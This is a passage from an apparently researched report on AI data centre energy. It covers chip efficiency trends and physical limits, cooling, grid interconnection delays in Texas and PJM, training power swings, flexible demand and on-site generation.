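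This makes the power forecasts for 2030 look reasonable. Epoch AI's 6 GW projection assumed an eightfold gain from better chips and 8-bit arithmetic together, and Rubin already provides most of it. The gain is similar for a whole site. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* allows 5 MW for 1,152 chips, or 4,340 watts each, compared with 1,700 for an H100. At that power, Rubin performs 6.9 times as many operations per joule as the H100. Lower utilisation could cancel part of this gain, because faster chips are harder to keep busy.

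### The rate of improvement

The 40% annual improvement among leading AI chips doubles their energy efficiency every two years, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). Google's TPU chips have improved at the same rate. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports that their peak performance per watt rose 29-fold between 2017 and 2025, but this compares 16-bit arithmetic on the oldest chip with 8-bit on the newest. With 16-bit arithmetic on both, the gain is about 15-fold, or 40% a year.

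The efficiency of Google's chips rose by only 6% between the 2021 and 2023 generations, then more than fivefold by 2025. Comparing only two chips can therefore give a misleading idea of the trend.

Studies cited in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) found that the number of operations computers perform per joule doubled every 1.5 years from 1946 to 2000 and every 2.7 years after that.

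Some sources of past gains are running out. In his talk *Hardware for Deep Learning*, Nvidia's chief scientist, Dally (2023), broke down a thousandfold increase in the speed of a single Nvidia chip over about ten years. Simpler number formats contributed a factor of 16, more complex instructions 12.5, better manufacturing 2.5 and skipping zeros 2. These factors describe speed, but the first two also save energy. Fetching and decoding an instruction took about 30 picojoules on an older manufacturing process, 20 times as much as a 16-bit multiply-add. When one instruction starts a small matrix multiplication instead, this overhead falls to about a fifth of the total energy, so larger instructions can save little more.

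### Where the energy goes

A conventional chip represents a 1 or a 0 by whether a tiny part of a circuit holds electric charge. Each time a transistor switches, the circuit has to charge or discharge the next transistor and the wire that leads to it, and the stored energy turns into heat. For a wire, that energy is

energy = ½ × capacitance × voltage²,

where capacitance is the amount of charge the wire holds per volt. Ho and colleagues use a capacitance of 2 picofarads per centimetre. At 0.7 volts, charging one centimetre of wire takes about 0.5 picojoules, more than two-thirds of what an H100 uses for a whole 16-bit operation. That moves a single bit.

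Smaller transistors need less energy to switch, but the capacitance of a centimetre of wire has hardly changed since 2007. Wires have therefore used a growing share of the energy. A 2004 study found that wires used about half of the switching energy, and Ho and colleagues think they now use most of it. Transistors also leak current when they are off, but a 2014 study found that this leakage accounted for under 2% of a processor's energy.

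Moving a number can cost far more than multiplying it. Karfakis, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TokenJoule*, collected energy costs for the A100, most of them from published measurements. For 16-bit numbers, they work out as follows:

| Operation on an A100 | Picojoules | Equivalent number of FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| One FLOP in a matrix multiplication | 0.7 | 1 |
| Read a number from memory next to the processing unit | 25 | 36 |
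| Read it from the shared cache | 75 | 108 |
| Send it to another chip in the same server | 128 | 183 |
| Read it from main memory | 210 | 300 |

Chips reduce the energy used to move data by using each number many times. Multiplying two 8,192-by-8,192 matrices takes about 5,500 FLOP for every number moved to or from main memory. Given the energy an A100 uses for arithmetic and memory access, main memory would account for about 5% of the energy. For 900-by-900 matrices, it would account for a third. When a model generates one answer at a time, each parameter is used in only two FLOP per token, so reading it from main memory uses 150 times as much energy as the arithmetic.

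Google's TPUs contain a grid of multipliers, each of which passes its data to the next. Jouppi (2025) says in *Architectures for the AI Era* that this lets the chip use each number it fetches more than 100 times and cuts the overhead per operation more than tenfold.

Moving data takes a noticeable share of the energy even in large matrix multiplications. *Joule is FLOP* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the energy Nvidia's B200 uses to multiply 8-bit matrices with sides of 8,192. Data movement took 17.9% of the total, including 8.0 percentage points for the cache and 3.8 for main memory.

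The B200 was running at its limit of 1,000 watts, where it lowers its clock speed to avoid exceeding the limit. The time for a calculation then depends on energy:

time ≈ energy / power limit.

Liu and colleagues rewrote the software to move less data, which cut data movement's share of the energy to 12.6%. Compared with the best version in Nvidia's library, their program needed 0.6% more clock cycles but finished 5% faster, because the chip could run at a higher clock speed. Gains across 60 other matrix shapes averaged 5% on the B200 and 7% on the H100. Better software can therefore save some energy in large multiplications, but much less than a new generation of chips does.

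More memory could save more energy. Karfakis and colleagues modelled the training of a 70-billion-parameter model on 64 A100s. Doubling each chip's memory capacity would cut energy use by 28%, because the chips could store intermediate results instead of recalculating them and would not have to split layers as finely. If the software kept dividing the work in the same way, none of the hardware upgrades they modelled would save more than 6%. Their energy predictions for real training runs on two to eight chips were off by an average of 3%.

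### Landauer's bound

In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information must release heat. The minimum for one bit is

energy per erased bit = k × T × ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the absolute temperature. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. One joule could therefore erase at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits, a figure also given in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026).

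One FLOP erases many bits because it uses many logic gates. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. An output of 0 could come from any of the other three input pairs, and the information about which one it was is lost once the circuit overwrites the inputs.

Ho and colleagues estimate that a simple 4-bit multiplier needs at least 300 transistors, of which about a tenth switch in each operation. A 16-bit multiplier would need about 16 times as many, so about 480 would switch. If each switch erased one bit, Landauer's minimum for the multiplication would be 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules. The H100 uses about 500,000 times as much.

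Part of the gap comes from the gates themselves. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) estimates that a modern gate releases 1,000 to 1,000,000 times Landauer's minimum each time it switches. Chips also contain many transistors that do no arithmetic. The H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit FLOP it completes per clock cycle, though some of those transistors handle other number formats.

Conventional chips will reach other limits long before Landauer's. At Landauer's minimum energy, random thermal motion would often flip bits, and reliable storage probably takes 10 to 100 times that energy. Lowering the voltage saves energy, but below about 0.2 volts the circuits become so slow that leakage during each operation outweighs the saving. A chip also uses energy to charge its wires, however little information they carry.

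### The limit for conventional chips

Nearly all of today's processors use a technology called CMOS. Ho and colleagues estimated its maximum efficiency by adding the energy for transistors to the energy for wires:

energy per FLOP = energy per switch × switches + capacitance per metre × wire length × wires × voltage².

They used 4-bit operations and chose a range for each input.

| Input | Range |
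|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules |
| Switches per FLOP, and wires charged | 30 to 3,000 |
| Wire capacitance | 0.2 to 2 picofarads per centimetre |
| Average wire length | 12.5 to 190 nanometres |
| Voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts |

The lower ends of these ranges are optimistic. For example, the shortest wire length is based on transistors close to the smallest that silicon may allow, and the lowest capacitance is a tenth of today's. Ho and colleagues drew random values from the ranges and got a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit FLOP per joule. At the midpoints of the ranges on a logarithmic scale, the wires and the transistors use about the same amount of energy.

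If the energy of an operation grows with the square of the number of bits, the estimated limit for 16-bit arithmetic is 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per joule, 207 times the H100's efficiency. One standard deviation in either direction is a factor of five, so the remaining improvement could easily be as little as 40-fold or as much as 1,000-fold. If efficiency grows by 40% a year from 2022, chips will reach the central estimate around 2038, the low one around 2033 and the high one around 2043.

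Rubin provides a check on the conversion between formats. It is 240 to 310 times less efficient than the estimated limit in 4-bit arithmetic, but only 130 to 170 times less efficient in 16-bit arithmetic, because it gains less from shorter numbers than the square rule predicts. The only wires included in the estimate are the short ones around the arithmetic circuits, so chips that have to fetch data from distant memory will probably fall short of it.

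*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is more pessimistic, stating that the CMOS limit is usually estimated at about 0.1 picojoules per operation. Rubin's 8-bit operations already use close to that much energy and its 4-bit operations use less, so the figure cannot be a general limit for low-precision arithmetic.

Dally reports that a small Nvidia test chip performed 95.6 trillion 4-bit operations per joule when half of the input values were zero, five to six times Rubin's efficiency. It did this at 0.46 volts, its lowest operating voltage. The chip's clock speed ranges from 152 to 1,760 megahertz, so doing the same work in the same time would take about 12 times as many circuits at the lowest speed as at the highest. In a large training run, the extra circuits would also mean more chips exchanging data.

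Buyers have had little reason to make that trade. Ho and colleagues calculate that an H100, which sold for about $30,000 in 2023, would use only about $3,000 of electricity over five years. The shortage of power is changing this. Jouppi and colleagues write that chip designers now value performance per watt more than performance per dollar.

### Lower precision, optical links and reversible circuits

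Shorter numbers save energy because they take less energy to move and need simpler circuits. In figures that Dally cites for an older manufacturing process, multiplying two 32-bit integers takes 3.1 picojoules and multiplying two 8-bit integers takes 0.2. Multiplying numbers a quarter as long thus takes about a sixteenth of the energy, which fits the rule that multiplication energy grows with the square of the numbers' length. The energy for an addition falls less, from 0.1 to 0.03 picojoules.

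Rubin can also store parameters in about 3 bits each. Each 3-bit code points to one of eight values in a small table, and the chip multiplies in 8-bit arithmetic (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*, 2026). This reduces the data read for each parameter by about a quarter compared with a common 4-bit format, but does not reduce the energy used for multiplication.

In early tests, Nvidia's Rubin showed a smaller gain over the GB300 than the company advertises over the older GB200. Nvidia advertises up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt as the GB200. The cloud company CoreWeave measured a gain of that size at about 150 tokens per second per user, but its GB200 was running software from 2025. Ibarra and colleagues compared the same Rubin results with a GB300 running software from July 2026. Rubin produced about twice as many tokens per megawatt at speeds up to 100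 tokens per second and about four times as many at 200. These tests measured text generation on a pre-production rack, so they are weak evidence about training.

Optical links can save less because networks use a smaller share of the power. Hashrate Index reports that Nvidia's newest Ethernet switch, which has its optical parts in the same package as the chip, is five times as power-efficient as earlier models. At a GB200 site, switches and other computing equipment outside the servers take about 9% of the power. Even if all of that equipment became five times as efficient, the site would save only about 7% of its power.

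Reversible circuits would recover the energy stored as charge in transistors and wires instead of losing it as heat. They could in principle use less energy than Landauer's bound allows for ordinary circuits, because they avoid erasing information. But they waste little energy only if they charge and discharge slowly, so this approach too would need more circuits for the same speed. Ho and colleagues leave reversible circuits out of their estimate because designers would have to rework circuits substantially to keep signals in step.

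### Heat and distance

Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses becomes heat. Halving the distance between chips in every direction halves the travel time of signals but puts eight times as much power into the same volume. There is a similar conflict inside the chip, where spreading the wires out would lower their capacitance and save energy, but signals would have further to go. Even in a vacuum, light travels only 16 centimetres during one clock cycle of an H100.

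Packing chips closely matters most for the links inside a rack. These links run over copper, which can carry such fast signals only a couple of metres. If heat forced builders to spread 72 chips over several racks, they would have to use optical links, which need more power, or accept smaller groups of fast-connected chips. With smaller groups, training runs would start to lose efficiency at a smaller size.

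Racks have therefore become much hotter. A rack of 72 GB200 chips draws roughly 120 to 130 kilowatts. Supermicro designs its cooling for 227 kilowatts per Vera Rubin rack, which also holds 72 chips. 3DTested's *Nvidia shows off Rubin Ultra with 600,000-Watt Kyber racks and infrastructure* reports that racks planned for 2027 could draw up to 600 kilowatts.

Air cannot practically remove this much heat. A 227-kilowatt rack would need about 12.6 cubic metres of air per second if the air warmed by 15°C as it passed through. With the same temperature rise, 3.6 litres of water per second could remove the heat, because water absorbs about 3,500 times as much heat per unit of volume.

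In a liquid-cooled rack, coolant flows through metal plates that absorb heat from the chips. The coolant then passes the heat to a separate stream of water, which releases it outdoors, as Ostrovsky describes. Google has cooled all its training chips this way since 2018, and Vera Rubin racks use only liquid cooling. According to Nvidia, liquid also cools the metal bar that distributes current inside the rack.

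Coolant can enter a Vera Rubin rack at 45°C. Outdoor air is nearly always cooler than that, so a site designed for these racks can release the heat without chillers, the refrigeration machines that use much of the power in conventional cooling. Ibarra and colleagues still assume no saving in their comparison, because most data centres also have to accommodate other equipment.

Liquid cooling adds little to the price. DIGITIMES puts the cost of liquid cooling for one Vera Rubin rack at about $55,710, 17% more than for the previous model. This cooling cost is about 2% of the $2.9 million per rack implied by Epoch AI's 10 GW scenario, which used an earlier generation of 72-chip racks.

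## Connecting large data centres to the grid

Developers have built some large AI data centres in under two years, but fully connecting one to the US grid can take five to ten. Grid operators have to study how the new demand would affect the grid, and utilities may then have to build lines and substations. In Texas, developers have asked to connect more than five times as much demand as the grid has ever served at once, though they will probably never build most of what they have proposed. Training also causes problems for the grid because thousands of chips raise and lower their power use together. Data centres could connect sooner if they agreed to use less power in the few hours a year when the grid is under most strain.

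### From application to connection

A local utility usually owns the wires that reach a data centre. A grid operator plans the main lines for a whole region and keeps supply and demand in balance. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) does this for most of Texas, and PJM does it for Washington, D.C., and 13 states in the Mid-Atlantic and Midwest. Interconnection typically has four steps:

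1. The developer applies, giving the site's location, its peak demand and the date it needs power.
2. Engineers add the new demand to a computer model of the grid. They then simulate failures, such as losing a transformer and then a line, and check whether the remaining equipment could cope.
3. The utility works out which upgrades the site needs and what they cost. The developer signs an agreement and posts a deposit.
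4. The utility orders the equipment and builds the upgrades. The site can draw power once the grid operator gives its final approval.

Grid connection studies are slow partly because electricity spreads over every available path, so one project affects others far away. ERCOT used to study large users one at a time. Each new project could invalidate the studies of projects further along, and engineers then had to repeat them (ERCOT, 2026).

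In June 2026, Texas regulators approved a system in which ERCOT studies all eligible sites of 75 MW or more as a group. ERCOT planned the following schedule for the first group, called Batch Zero.

| Planned date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 2026 | Developers submit technical studies |
| August 2026 | ERCOT decides which projects qualify |
| Spring 2027 | ERCOT tells each developer how much power the grid can supply |
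| Second quarter of 2027 | Developers post financial security and prove they control their sites |
| Autumn 2027 | ERCOT publishes the final plan for new lines |

Even if the process stayed on schedule, the final plan would come more than a year after the first step, and utilities would then have to build the upgrades. A project might get all the power its developer requested, part of it, or none until a later batch. Developers who missed Batch Zero cannot apply for the next batch until summer 2027.

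### Waiting times for users, power plants and equipment

McEntush, an investor at Andreessen Horowitz, estimates that fully connecting a large data centre to the grid can take 5 to 10 years. Many developers now connect in phases so they can use some power before the utility finishes all the upgrades.

Power plants wait in a separate queue to connect to the grid. The median US plant waited less than 20 months in 2005 and 55 months in 2023, according to Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*. Even when a data centre has all the wires it needs, its region may be short of power because new plants are still waiting to connect.

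In early 2025, the International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated that building a new transmission line takes four to eight years in advanced economies and that buyers could wait up to four years for a large transformer. In 2026, the IEA reported that transformer supply had tightened further over the previous year.

| What a developer or utility needs | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| The data centre itself | Under 2 years at the fastest sites |
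| A large transformer | Up to 4 years |
| A grid connection for a US power plant | 4.6 years (median in 2023) |
| A new transmission line | 4–8 years |
| A full grid connection for a large US data centre | 5–10 years |

Some of these waits overlap, so the total wait is shorter than their sum. But utilities rarely order equipment for a project before the studies show what it needs.

Texas is trying to add transmission capacity before demand grows by building 765-kilovolt lines, which run at more than twice the voltage of its existing main lines. A higher voltage lets a line carry the same power with less current, which reduces losses. ERCOT's *2025 Report on Existing and Potential Electric System Constraints and Needs* (2025) lists 1,329 miles (2,139 kilometres) of these lines as already approved.

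China builds power plants and transmission lines much faster. It added about 430 GW of generating capacity in 2024, roughly nine times as much as the United States, though most of it was solar and wind power, which on average produce well below their capacity. Its state-owned grid company began building a 3,300-kilometre line from Xinjiang to Anhui in 2016 and put it into service in 2019. The line can carry 12 GW, enough for several of the largest AI sites now planned. Since 2022, the government has also steered data centres towards eight regional hubs, several in inland provinces with plentiful power. However, US export controls limit China's supply of advanced chips, so its grid has faced less pressure from very large AI sites.

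### How Texas reached 474 gigawatts of requests

ERCOT was tracking 63 GW of connection requests from large users in December 2024 and 226 GW in November 2025, according to *System Planning and Weatherization Update* (Hobbs, 2025), a presentation to its board. By June 2026, the total was 474 GW, about 90% of it for data centres, as ERCOT's chief executive told the Texas Senate in *ERCOT Update* (Vegas, 2026). Record demand on the Texas grid is a little over 90 GW.

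These requests are a poor guide to future demand. Developers often apply at several sites when they intend to build at only one, so a company planning a single 1 GW data centre can add 5 GW to the queue by applying at five sites. Some applicants have no customer yet. Slow studies probably make this worse, because a developer who expects to wait years has good reason to apply early and in many places.

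Applying is also cheap. McEntush reports that Texas charges a $100,000 study fee and a deposit of $50,000 per megawatt, which makes the deposit $50 million for a 1 GW site. A developer whose project falls too far behind can lose its place but forfeits only 20% of the deposit, plus whatever the utility has already spent. For a 1 GW site, that 20% is $10 million, or about 0.04% of the $24 billion that the buildings and chips would cost at the prices in Epoch AI's 10 GW scenario.

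Cobler (2026), in *As data centers seek to tap Texas' energy*, reports that recent forecasts implied Texas would have to more than quadruple its energy production in six years. ERCOT, which produces the forecasts, says premature requests have made them wrong. It considered scaling down the requests according to how many earlier projects had started on time. Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* reports that ERCOT instead recommended planning new lines around projects that qualify for Batch Zero.

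ERCOT's provisional sorting in September 2026 left a much shorter list. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* gives the results.

| ERCOT's category | Projects | Requested demand |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the capacity from earlier studies | 204 | 66.4 GW |
| Capacity depends on the group study | 158 | 127.9 GW |
| Must wait for a later batch | 373 | 302.2 GW |

Only about 13% of the requested demand is in the most secure category. Even that amount is probably much more than developers will build soon. The property company Cushman & Wakefield estimates that Texas has about 3.4 GW of data centres in operation and another 4.7 GW under construction.

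The queue for power plants is inflated as well. In June 2026, it held 1,949 requests totalling 463 GW, of which 72% was solar power and battery storage. About 23 GW of new plants joined the Texas grid in 2024 and 2025 combined. At that rate, connecting everything in the queue would take 40 years. Requests for gas plants tripled from 26 GW in October 2024 to 78 GW in June 2026.

### The two pauses in Texas

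On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre in ERCOT's connection process. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026) says the state must finish the audit before any project moves forward. The same day, ERCOT's *Update Regarding Batch Zero Timelines and Processes* (2026) announced that ERCOT would miss the August deadline for classifying projects. ERCOT also stopped approving new connections for data centres of 75 MW or more.

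The order exempted sites under construction that already had ERCOT's approval to connect, according to Houston Public Media's *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (2026). It also exempted sites that generate all their own power. But McEntush reports that it delayed 17 data centres that had completed every other ERCOT step.

A second pause began on September 21, when Abbott told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centres. The agency resumed on November 16, but a permit to build does not give a site a grid connection. As of November 28, the National Law Review had found no sign that the pause on connections had ended, although some news reports took the agency's move to mean that Texas had lifted its freeze.

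ERCOT planned to finish the audit by December 10 and present it to the state's utility commission on December 17, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). The delay could continue after that, because Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has promised a moratorium on data centres.

The energy research company BNEF estimated that the Texas audit could delay 49.8 GW of projects and cost them up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). The effect on AI capacity is probably much smaller, since 49.8 GW is more than ten times what developers have under construction in Texas.

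### PJM's shortage of power plants

PJM buys capacity in advance by paying power plants to promise they will be available. Its auction for the year starting in mid-2028 fell 6,831 MW short of the amount PJM considers necessary. The Energy News Beat's *Who Pays for the Data Center's Power Plant?* (2026) reports that PJM secured a reserve of 14.4% above expected peak demand, against a target of 20%. The shortfall leaves less power to spare if plants fail during extreme weather, but it does not mean that the region will run out.

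PJM forecast in 2025 that peak demand would rise by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with data centres accounting for 30 GW of the increase. It says data centre demand could rise by 70 GW by 2038 (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*).

PJM proposed a one-time purchase to fill the gap. It would offer contracts of up to 15 years to new power plants, which would have to be running by 2032. In September 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the US power market, suspended the plan for five months. National Law Review's *FERC Suspends PJM’s Reliability Backstop Auction* (2026) explains that FERC approved much of the design but doubted that PJM would charge the right customers.

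By November, utilities had lowered their forecasts for large users, and PJM might need to buy as little as 630 MW, according to Howland (2026), in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*. The planned purchase had shrunk by up to 91% in about three months, although no new plants had been built. Forecasts for 2028 are sensitive to which projects the utilities count.

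PJM has also proposed new rules for users of 50 MW or more. The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026) describes a process that would study new users and new power plants together within 12 months, which PJM says is twice as fast as the current process. Users could choose a firm supply or a non-firm supply that PJM could interrupt. PJM expects to accept the first applications in late November 2027, so the first studies would finish around the end of 2028, and any construction would come after that.

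### Electricity prices and local opposition

PJM's capacity price rose from $28.92 per megawatt per day for 2024/25 to $325 for 2028/29, the maximum its rules allow. The yearly cost of capacity rose from $2.2 billion to $16.4 billion, and households pay part of it. New Jersey's utility regulator said in June 2025 that PJM's capacity prices were the main reason for increases of about $23 to $28 in monthly bills.

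High capacity prices do little to discourage the companies that build AI data centres. At $325 per megawatt-day, a 1 GW site would pay about $119 million a year for capacity, compared with about $4.8 billion a year for its buildings and chips if the owner spread their $24 billion cost over five years.

Data centres can also lower other customers' bills. *Data Centers Can Lower Your Electric Bill*, from the energy advocacy group Life:Powered, points out that a large new customer can help pay for existing plants and lines. Alabama Power plans to cut its customers' rates by $160 million in 2027 and attributes this mainly to revenue from data centres. The effect probably depends on how much spare capacity a region has. New users share the cost of spare capacity where there is plenty, but in a region as short of it as PJM's, they can raise the price of capacity for everyone.

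Disputes over costs can delay projects. Howland (2026) reports in *DOE Presses PJM On Ratepayer Protections From Large Load Costs* that FERC suspended PJM's purchase largely because of a cost dispute, and that the US Department of Energy then urged PJM to make large users pay for the supply they need. Local objections to noise and water use also matter. The Texas audit covers both, and in September 2026 the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, voted to pause new data centre applications, according to DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*.

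### Power swings during training

The jumps in power demand within a training step grow with the number of chips. At 667 watts per H100, a cluster of 100,000 could raise or lower demand on the grid by 67 MW within a second.

Power plants cannot follow such rapid changes. NVIDIA says they take 1 to 90 minutes to respond to a sudden rise in demand. Until then, the rest of the grid has to absorb the difference, and other customers' voltage can rise or fall.

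Repeated swings in power demand are more dangerous than a single jump. Every grid naturally oscillates at certain frequencies, and small swings at one of them can build up into large oscillations. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a study by Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, analysed measurements from a training run on H100s and found that most of the variation in power was between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second.

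| Cycles per second | What can oscillate |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | Distant parts of the grid, linked by long lines |
| 1 to 2.5 | Generators in the same plant or in neighbouring plants |
| 7 to more than 100 | The shafts of large turbines |

The measured swings overlap with the first two ranges. Abrupt changes in power also contain weaker, faster components, which could reach the frequencies at which turbine shafts naturally vibrate. If a shaft vibrates for long enough, the metal can weaken and break.

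Choukse and colleagues report no case in which training damaged a turbine. Their closest comparison is an incident in January 2019, when a faulty generating unit in Florida caused power to oscillate by about 200 MW. The oscillations caused no serious disruption, but they stopped only when operators shut the unit down. About 300,000 H100s working in step could produce a swing of the same size.

Splitting a training run among several sites would not solve the problem if they exchanged gradients at every step. Their power use would rise and fall together, as *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) explains, so the grid would face the same swings in demand at several points.

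### Smoothing the swings

Utilities can limit how quickly a site changes its demand and how much its power may fluctuate. Choukse and colleagues compared three ways to meet these limits.

One way to smooth out swings in power demand is to give the chips pointless work during pauses in training. A program called Firefly monitors each chip about every millisecond and starts extra matrix multiplications when activity drops. It can hold power at any level up to the chip's maximum and slows training by less than 5%. But it takes up many of the servers' ordinary processors, and a fault in the extra work can crash the training run. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports that a simpler program, which runs all the time, removed the swings on a large training cluster.

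Nvidia built a similar function into the GB200. The operator sets a minimum power level, and the chip burns extra energy whenever its power draw would otherwise fall below that level. In a simulation with the minimum set at 90% of the chip's rated power, this raised energy use by 10.5%. If the same percentage applied to the 310 GWh used to train Grok 4, it would add about 33 GWh, costing $2.6 million at an assumed price of $80 per megawatt-hour. The site would not need a larger grid connection, because its maximum power would not rise.

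However, the GB200 cannot meet the strictest limits. Its minimum power draw can be no higher than 90% of rated power, and brief peaks still reach at least 110%, so the range is at least 20% of rated power. A utility that allowed a 100 MW training job to vary by only 10 MW would require a range of no more than 10%.

Energy storage in the racks avoids the waste. It charges while the chips pause and discharges while they calculate, which can also lower the site's peak demand. The amount of storage needed for a regular cycle is

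energy = swing × share of time at high power × share at low power × cycle length.

Suppose 100,000 H100s spend 70% of each 20-second cycle at high power, and their power draw swings by 67 MW. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) gives 55–80% as the typical share of a cycle spent at high power. To even out the swing, the racks would need to store only about 78 kilowatt-hours in total, as much as the battery of one electric car. They would have to absorb it at up to 47 MW, so the storage has to charge very quickly.

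Starting and stopping a run takes far more storage than smoothing its regular power swings. If a utility let the site change its demand by only 10 MW per minute, stopping the same cluster would take almost 7 minutes and require about 3.7 megawatt-hours of storage, nearly 50 times as much. Choukse and colleagues therefore recommend using storage for the regular swings and the chips' own controls for starts and stops. They tested parts of this combination on real hardware and other parts only in simulation.

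### When data centres drop off together

Data centres protect their equipment by switching to backup power when the grid's voltage dips. If many do so at once, demand drops suddenly while power plants keep producing the same amount. The generators then speed up, and some may shut down to prevent damage.

On July 10, 2024, a faulty high-voltage line in northern Virginia caused six voltage dips in 82 seconds, and about 1,500 MW of data centre demand disconnected from the grid. A review by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards, found that some sites' equipment counted the dips and switched to backup power after three within a minute. Staff then had to reconnect those sites by hand.

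In November 2026, PJM proposed rules to prevent a repeat of another incident, which happened on July 22 that year. McEntush mentions a 2026 event in Virginia, probably the same one, and says the grid handled it well.

The Texas grid is less able to absorb a sudden loss of demand because it has few connections to other grids. McEntush reports that, under some conditions, the grid's operator, ERCOT, can lose only about 3.2 GW of demand at once without problems. Two sites the size of Colossus 2 could draw that much at full power.

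The main remedy is to require data centres to stay connected through brief dips. In Texas, ERCOT has to assess whether a large computing site can do so before the site can request permission to draw power. Owners may have to change the settings of their backup systems or buy equipment that tolerates larger dips. Demand can also drop suddenly when a training run crashes, and McEntush has heard of AI companies running dummy jobs afterwards to slow the fall.

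### Flexible demand

Utilities build enough capacity for the hottest and coldest days, so much of it stands idle for the rest of the year. A data centre that used less power on those days could connect without adding to the peak. Norris, Profeta and colleagues, in *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), estimated how much new demand the US grid could serve this way. They took past hourly demand in 22 regions, which together account for 95% of US electricity demand, and added a constant new demand to every hour. Whenever the total exceeded the region's past peak, the new users had to cut their use by the difference. In simplified form,

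share cut = sum over all hours of max(0, old demand + new demand − peak) / (new demand × 8,760),

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year.

| Share of yearly use that new users give up | New demand the grid could serve |
|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW |
| 0.5% | 98 GW |
| 1% | 126 GW |

A cut of 0.25% equals a complete shutdown for 22 hours a year. Norris and colleagues found that the cuts would be spread over about 85 hours on average, because new users would usually need to give up only part of their power. For comparison, Smith and colleagues forecast that all US data centres will use an average of 74 GW in 2030.

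Losing 0.25% of a year's use of a data centre would cost an AI company little. If the buildings and chips for a 1 GW site cost $4.8 billion a year, the loss would waste about $12 million, compared with $400 million if the finished site went without power for a month.

Some evidence suggests that AI data centres can temporarily reduce their power use. In a 2025 trial in Phoenix, Arizona, Colangelo and colleagues cut the power of a cluster of 256 chips by 25% for three hours. They slowed or paused jobs that could wait and kept the more urgent ones within their performance targets. But the cluster used well under a megawatt and ran a mixture of jobs. In a single large training run, slowing some chips would usually slow all of them.

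T&D World's *New Study Highlights Opportunities to Accommodate Load Growth in U.S. Power Systems* (2025) calls the 76 GW figure a first-order estimate. The estimate treats each region as a whole and does not account for whether local lines could carry the power to a particular site. It also assumes that plants could run for more hours without more breakdowns. Because the new users would all have to cut their power use at about the same times, grid operators would need to be sure that they would all comply.

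Texas has begun to adapt its rules to data centres that can reduce their demand on the grid. Under Batch Zero, a data centre can connect before the utility finishes its upgrades if it lets ERCOT, the grid operator, reduce its power automatically when nearby lines are overloaded. A site that builds its own generation can ask for a smaller grid connection. Regulators also approved a 760 MW campus beside an existing gas plant on condition that it can cut its power use or switch to backup power within 30 minutes of a call from ERCOT.

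## Power plants built for data centres

AI developers are building their own power plants because they can often get gas generators running years before a utility can connect a new site. By mid-2026, US developers had proposed about 90 GW of on-site generation, but only about 2 GW was operating, nearly all of it from gas turbines. The largest turbine maker is already selling delivery slots for 2030 to 2032, so developers are also buying converted jet engines, ship engines and fuel cells.

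### Why developers leave the grid

On-site power costs more than grid power but lets a developer avoid waiting years for a connection. Rabobank, a Dutch bank, estimates that it costs $100–165 per megawatt-hour, compared with $90–95 from the grid. For a 1 GW site running all year, the extra cost is $44 million to $660 million.

*How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) estimates that a site of this size can bring in $10–12 billion of revenue a year, so opening six months earlier would add $5–6 billion. Not all of that is profit, but even at the highest price for on-site power, the extra cost would take about eight years to match that revenue.

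Many developers plan to rely on their own generators only until they are connected to the grid, then keep them as backup instead of buying diesel ones. Others intend to stay off the grid permanently and pay a specialist company to run the plant.

Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid* uses permits, company filings and satellite images to track 59 US data centres that plan to generate their own power.

| Status of the power plant, mid-2026 | Projects | Capacity |
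|---|---|---|
| Announced | 33 | 53.3 GW |
| Permitted | 16 | 32.5 GW |
| Under construction | 6 | 1.1 GW |
| Operating | 4 | 2.0 GW |

Developers announced 92% of this capacity in 2025 or later, so many projects have had little time to progress. Thomas expects 2.8 to 3.2 GW to be operating by the end of 2026 and 5 to 13 GW by the end of 2027. Capacity would reach 13 GW if every project with a signed customer met its schedule. The plants already operating could supply about a tenth of the power that the AI sites in Epoch AI's database can draw.

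### Gas turbines, engines and fuel cells

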